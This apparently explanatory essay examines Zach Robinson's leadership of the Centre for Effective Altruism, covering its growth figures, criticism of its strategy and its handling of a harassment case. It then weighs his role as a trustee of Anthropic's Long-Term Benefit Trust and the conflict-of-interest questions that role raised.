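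For the last tier, CEA looked up former participants on LinkedIn. It lost access to the data in November 2025 and estimated the year's growth from earlier months. Roughly 30 per cent of the increase came from people who already had such jobs and were using CEA's programmes for the first time. Li and colleagues did not claim that CEA had caused the other career changes. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to lead CEA's evaluation work, commented on *CEA is growing again* that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but that he was still learning the job.

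CEA was also recovering from two years of decline and had based its targets on what its programme leads thought they could readily achieve, so 2024 was an easier year to improve on than most.

Total spending on comparable work rose by only 0.4 per cent, so the growth did not simply come from CEA spending more. For 2026, CEA set a lower growth goal of 10 to 15 per cent, to leave time to prepare for faster growth from 2027. Full-year results for 2026 are not yet available.

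The other aims went less well. CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three. Surveys suggested that EA's reputation was stable, but Robinson and Howie did not take credit for that. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA only maintained the other funds while it looked for people to run them.

### Is growth bad for truth-seeking?

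The most detailed criticism of the strategy is *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026), published in May 2026. hbesceli worked on local groups at CEA until 2021 and at one of its funds from 2025 to March 2026. The essay supports principles-first stewardship but argues that CEA is not practising it. If community builders already know which careers they want people to choose, "How can I do the most good?" is no longer an open question.

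hbesceli's best evidence is personal. From 2018 to 2021 hbesceli managed CEA's grants to local groups, and judged them largely by whether members had landed promising jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a financial reason to recommend jobs that CEA would recognise as important. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, and compares it to a university careers adviser whose job depends on students entering particular professions.

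The essay also argues that people had good reason to lose trust in EA after FTX, since EA's leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried, and that better publicity cannot restore that trust. CEA wants its messages to be "honest and positive", and hbesceli asks what happens when the truth about EA is not positive.

Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that asking a question doesn't help anyone unless someone acts on it. She accepted that every metric has flaws and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. Other readers thought hbesceli had given too little evidence that EA was "dying", and one pointed to a 2024 survey in which overall satisfaction was stable, though lower among longer-standing members. That survey was too early to show the effects of the new strategy.

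The claim that EA is dying is weak, but the point about incentives is strong. CEA left the local group grants out of its 2025 growth figures, so the old problem did not directly affect those figures. However, from 2027 it plans to focus on how many people make major contributions, such as changing career, and somebody at CEA has to decide which careers count. Activity on the forum, where people argue about such questions, was flat in 2025. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing member of the forum team was proud of meeting the growth targets but had mixed feelings about the change of focus. The writer thought it made sense to prioritise putting ideas into practice if the work of figuring out how to do good was healthy.

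### The harassment case

In February 2026 a former member of CEA's events team described how CEA had handled her harassment by a colleague (Fran, 2026, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*). She writes that in November 2024 the colleague sent Robinson, human resources and three others a document containing highly personal material about her, and that at least 11 employees eventually had access to it. She says CEA did not tell her about the document, and she learned of it only because one recipient told her privately. She also says CEA took no steps to protect her for about nine months.

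CEA opened an investigation after Fran approached its legal team in August 2025. Outside lawyers concluded that the conduct was harassment. CEA then imposed a no-contact order and promised training and new policies, but the colleague could still work in the same office and attend the same events. Fran found this intolerable and resigned.

She appealed to the board, which appointed a second outside investigator. By her account, this investigator found sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010 and concluded that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. She later added that the investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and deliberately ignored it.

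After the appeal, CEA began a process that led to the colleague's resignation, hired an experienced human resources manager and introduced a new policy on personal interactions at work. Robinson sent Fran a written apology, which she considered genuine. She also reached a settlement with CEA, which agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause. She had told the board that she intended to write publicly, and says she cannot know whether that prompted the changes.

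Robinson apologised publicly on 3 March 2026 and included himself among those whose action and inaction had harmed Fran. He said the document had contained complaints about another colleague's behaviour, and staff had focused on handling those confidentially. He called their failure to investigate the material about Fran a significant error and wrote that she should not have had to act first. He said CEA had begun training its staff but doubted that ordinary training would solve everything.

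His explanation covers some of the confusion but not the nine months of inaction. CEA could have handled the complaints in confidence and dealt separately with what the document said about Fran. New policies may not be enough, since EV had already rewritten its harassment rules after an earlier case. Robinson published his call for "heroic responsibility" during those nine months, when, by Fran's account, none of the recipients had reported the document.

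Fran replied the same day that the apology still did not explain why Robinson and the others had done nothing, or why the outcome changed so much after her appeal. She believed he was sorry, but she had no confidence in CEA's leadership.

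## What was his part in overseeing Anthropic, and did it conflict with his other work?

Robinson helped oversee Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He was running EV US at the time, and later CEA as well.

### How the Trust works

A company's board hires and supervises its chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors also weigh a public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But as Anthropic explained when it announced the Trust, directors still answer only to stockholders under this form, and the company set up the Trust to change that.

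The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only it holds. They are worth almost nothing as an investment, but they let the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the arrangement, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three. The number would rise as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic chose a gradual start because it considered the Trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes.

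Trustees own no Anthropic shares and get no part of its profits. They receive pay only for their time and service, according to Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the global development charity Evidence Action
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
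- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of EV US

Anthropic said it had looked for trustees with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits, but it did not explain why it chose each one. Robinson's documented grantmaking at Open Philanthropy had been in global health and wellbeing, not AI.

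The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Their terms last one year, and they can renew them without limit. They have to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, so the company keeps some influence. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that they must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

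### What could the trustees do if investors disagreed?

Suppose the trustees wanted Anthropic to delay a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, and investors wanted to release it. The trustees could not order a delay. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic has stated the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the company and ask it for information, though it may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. They would also get advance notice of a few major decisions.

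If Anthropic ignored the trustees' advice, the trustees could remove the directors they had elected and choose others who favoured a delay. Once the Trust's directors held a majority of seats, they could overrule or replace the chief executive. But the directors would not have to obey the trustees, and the law would still require them to consider stockholders' interests.

An empty seat could also leave the Trust without a majority. In October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. The forum user loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. He would therefore have made the decision if the three directors chosen by the Trust had disagreed with the other three.

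Investors could resist the Trust by changing it. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but in the original design a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without it. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Morley and colleagues described this override as a failsafe that protects stockholders.

The company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders can also enforce the Trust's terms. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue if trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's Trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so this rule probably lets stockholders fill that role. The trustees have to balance profit with the public interest, and an investor could argue in court that a very costly delay failed to strike that balance.

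### Was the Trust powerless?

The blog AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees whenever they liked. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large a supermajority the stockholders needed. Amazon and Google might reach it easily if they held enough shares. Stockholders might not even need to overrule the trustees, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid upsetting investors. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they would look bad.

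One reader imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to overrule the Trust, installing managers who cared only about profit and then selling at a higher price. Another was somewhat reassured because some of the trustees would probably have refused to join a sham. Their decision to join is weak evidence, because outsiders could not check what the trustees had seen.

Anthropic's charter has since answered part of the criticism. In October 2026, loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Any power to override the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the Trust could choose. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang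 wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

Four days after that article, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it completed the sale in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed that the Trust would generally elect a majority of the board. The company also announced a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which lets them decide who fills the three seats that the Trust does not control. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, by Zinner's account, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

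The activist in the reader's example would now have a much harder time, because buying every ordinary voting share would give them only 49.9 per cent of the general vote. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could still overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees joined them. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave.

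The Trust therefore seems to have considerable power against outside investors but much less against the people who run Anthropic. Whether that is a serious flaw depends on whom it is supposed to restrain. People who trust the founders and fear pressure for profit can be fairly satisfied with it, much more so than those who worry that the founders themselves will take too many risks.

### What the Trust did in Robinson's time

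According to Zinner, the Trust gained its present right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors in February 2026, the month after Robinson left. It may already have been entitled to elect a majority of the earlier, smaller board, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify the fundraising targets that would have triggered this.

When Robinson and Bahl left, Shah credited them with helping to build the Trust from the ground up. He mentioned the appointment of two directors, the software executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Shah gave no dates, but Kreps stepped down in May 2026 after about two years, so he must have joined in about mid-2024. The trustees made these appointments together, and no public record shows how Robinson voted or whether he suggested either man. Two directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

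It is also unclear how often the trustees challenged Anthropic's management in those years, or whether they changed any of its decisions. They could have influenced the company through private advice, but a trustee who did this well might leave little trace. Outsiders have no good way to distinguish such a trustee from one who did very little.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Robinson and Bahl had "concluded their terms". It gave no reason. Terms last only a year, so they could have chosen not to renew, or the other trustees could have wanted new people. Daniela Amodei thanked them and said the Trust "would not be where it is today without them".

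The same announcement introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as a new trustee. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other current trustees are Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and one seat is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research.

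Cuéllar's move also shows a limit to the trustees' independence. They have no stake in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a job there could still have a reason to please its leaders. Nothing suggests that Robinson wanted such a job, and he stayed at CEA.

### Did the post make Anthropic harder to criticise?

The forum commenter who worried about Robinson's ties to Open Philanthropy when CEA hired him was more certain about wanting him to have weaker ties to Anthropic. The commenter, who disclosed living with two Anthropic employees, wrote that people in EA might find it harder to speak out against the company if the head of CEA was affiliated with it. But the commenter still thought that getting someone of Robinson's ability was worth the drawback.

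Another reader connected this worry with a recent crisis at OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The reader believed that OpenAI's leadership had planned to use a director's mild public criticism of the company to force her off the board. The reader also accused EV of having "aggressively censored" its staff on important topics. Someone who had been subject to EV's rules on FTX replied that getting approval had been annoying, but EV had been fine with them publishing their comment.

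Robinson took part in the wider discussion about his appointment but does not appear to have answered the objection about Anthropic. In his defence, he could not profit from Anthropic's success through shares, and his job as a trustee was to hold the company to its mission, so he had a reason to want to hear about its failings. If he had used his position at CEA to protect Anthropic from criticism, he would have been doing both jobs badly.

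These points address Robinson's own possible bias better than they address the commenter's main concern, which was how other people would behave. Someone who wanted a job at CEA or an invitation to speak at one of its conferences might avoid criticizing Anthropic even if Robinson would have welcomed it. He also could not fully reassure people by describing what the trustees were doing, since overseeing a company usually involves confidential information.

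AI Lab Watch's attack on the Trust appeared on CEA's forum while Robinson was a trustee, and readers discussed it openly. This is decent evidence that CEA did not suppress criticism of Anthropic, but it cannot show how many people decided not to write any. The commenter seems about right that the conflict was real and worth watching, but not serious enough to rule him out.

His departure from the Trust removed the formal conflict. In a statement that Anthropic published under his CEA job title, he said he still admired the commitment of the company's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit. He was impressed by how far that commitment had lasted as the company grew, and grateful that Anthropic remained in the hands of "leaders who care deeply about its mission". He did not mention any particular risk, model or decision.

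People rarely criticise a company in its own announcement of their departure, and Bahl's statement was also warm, so Robinson's praise is weak evidence of how closely he had examined Anthropic's work. The praise is also consistent with his stated view that AI deserves much more weight than other existential risks. But having their chief executive publicly vouch for Anthropic's leaders would not have helped anyone at CEA who was already nervous about criticising the company.
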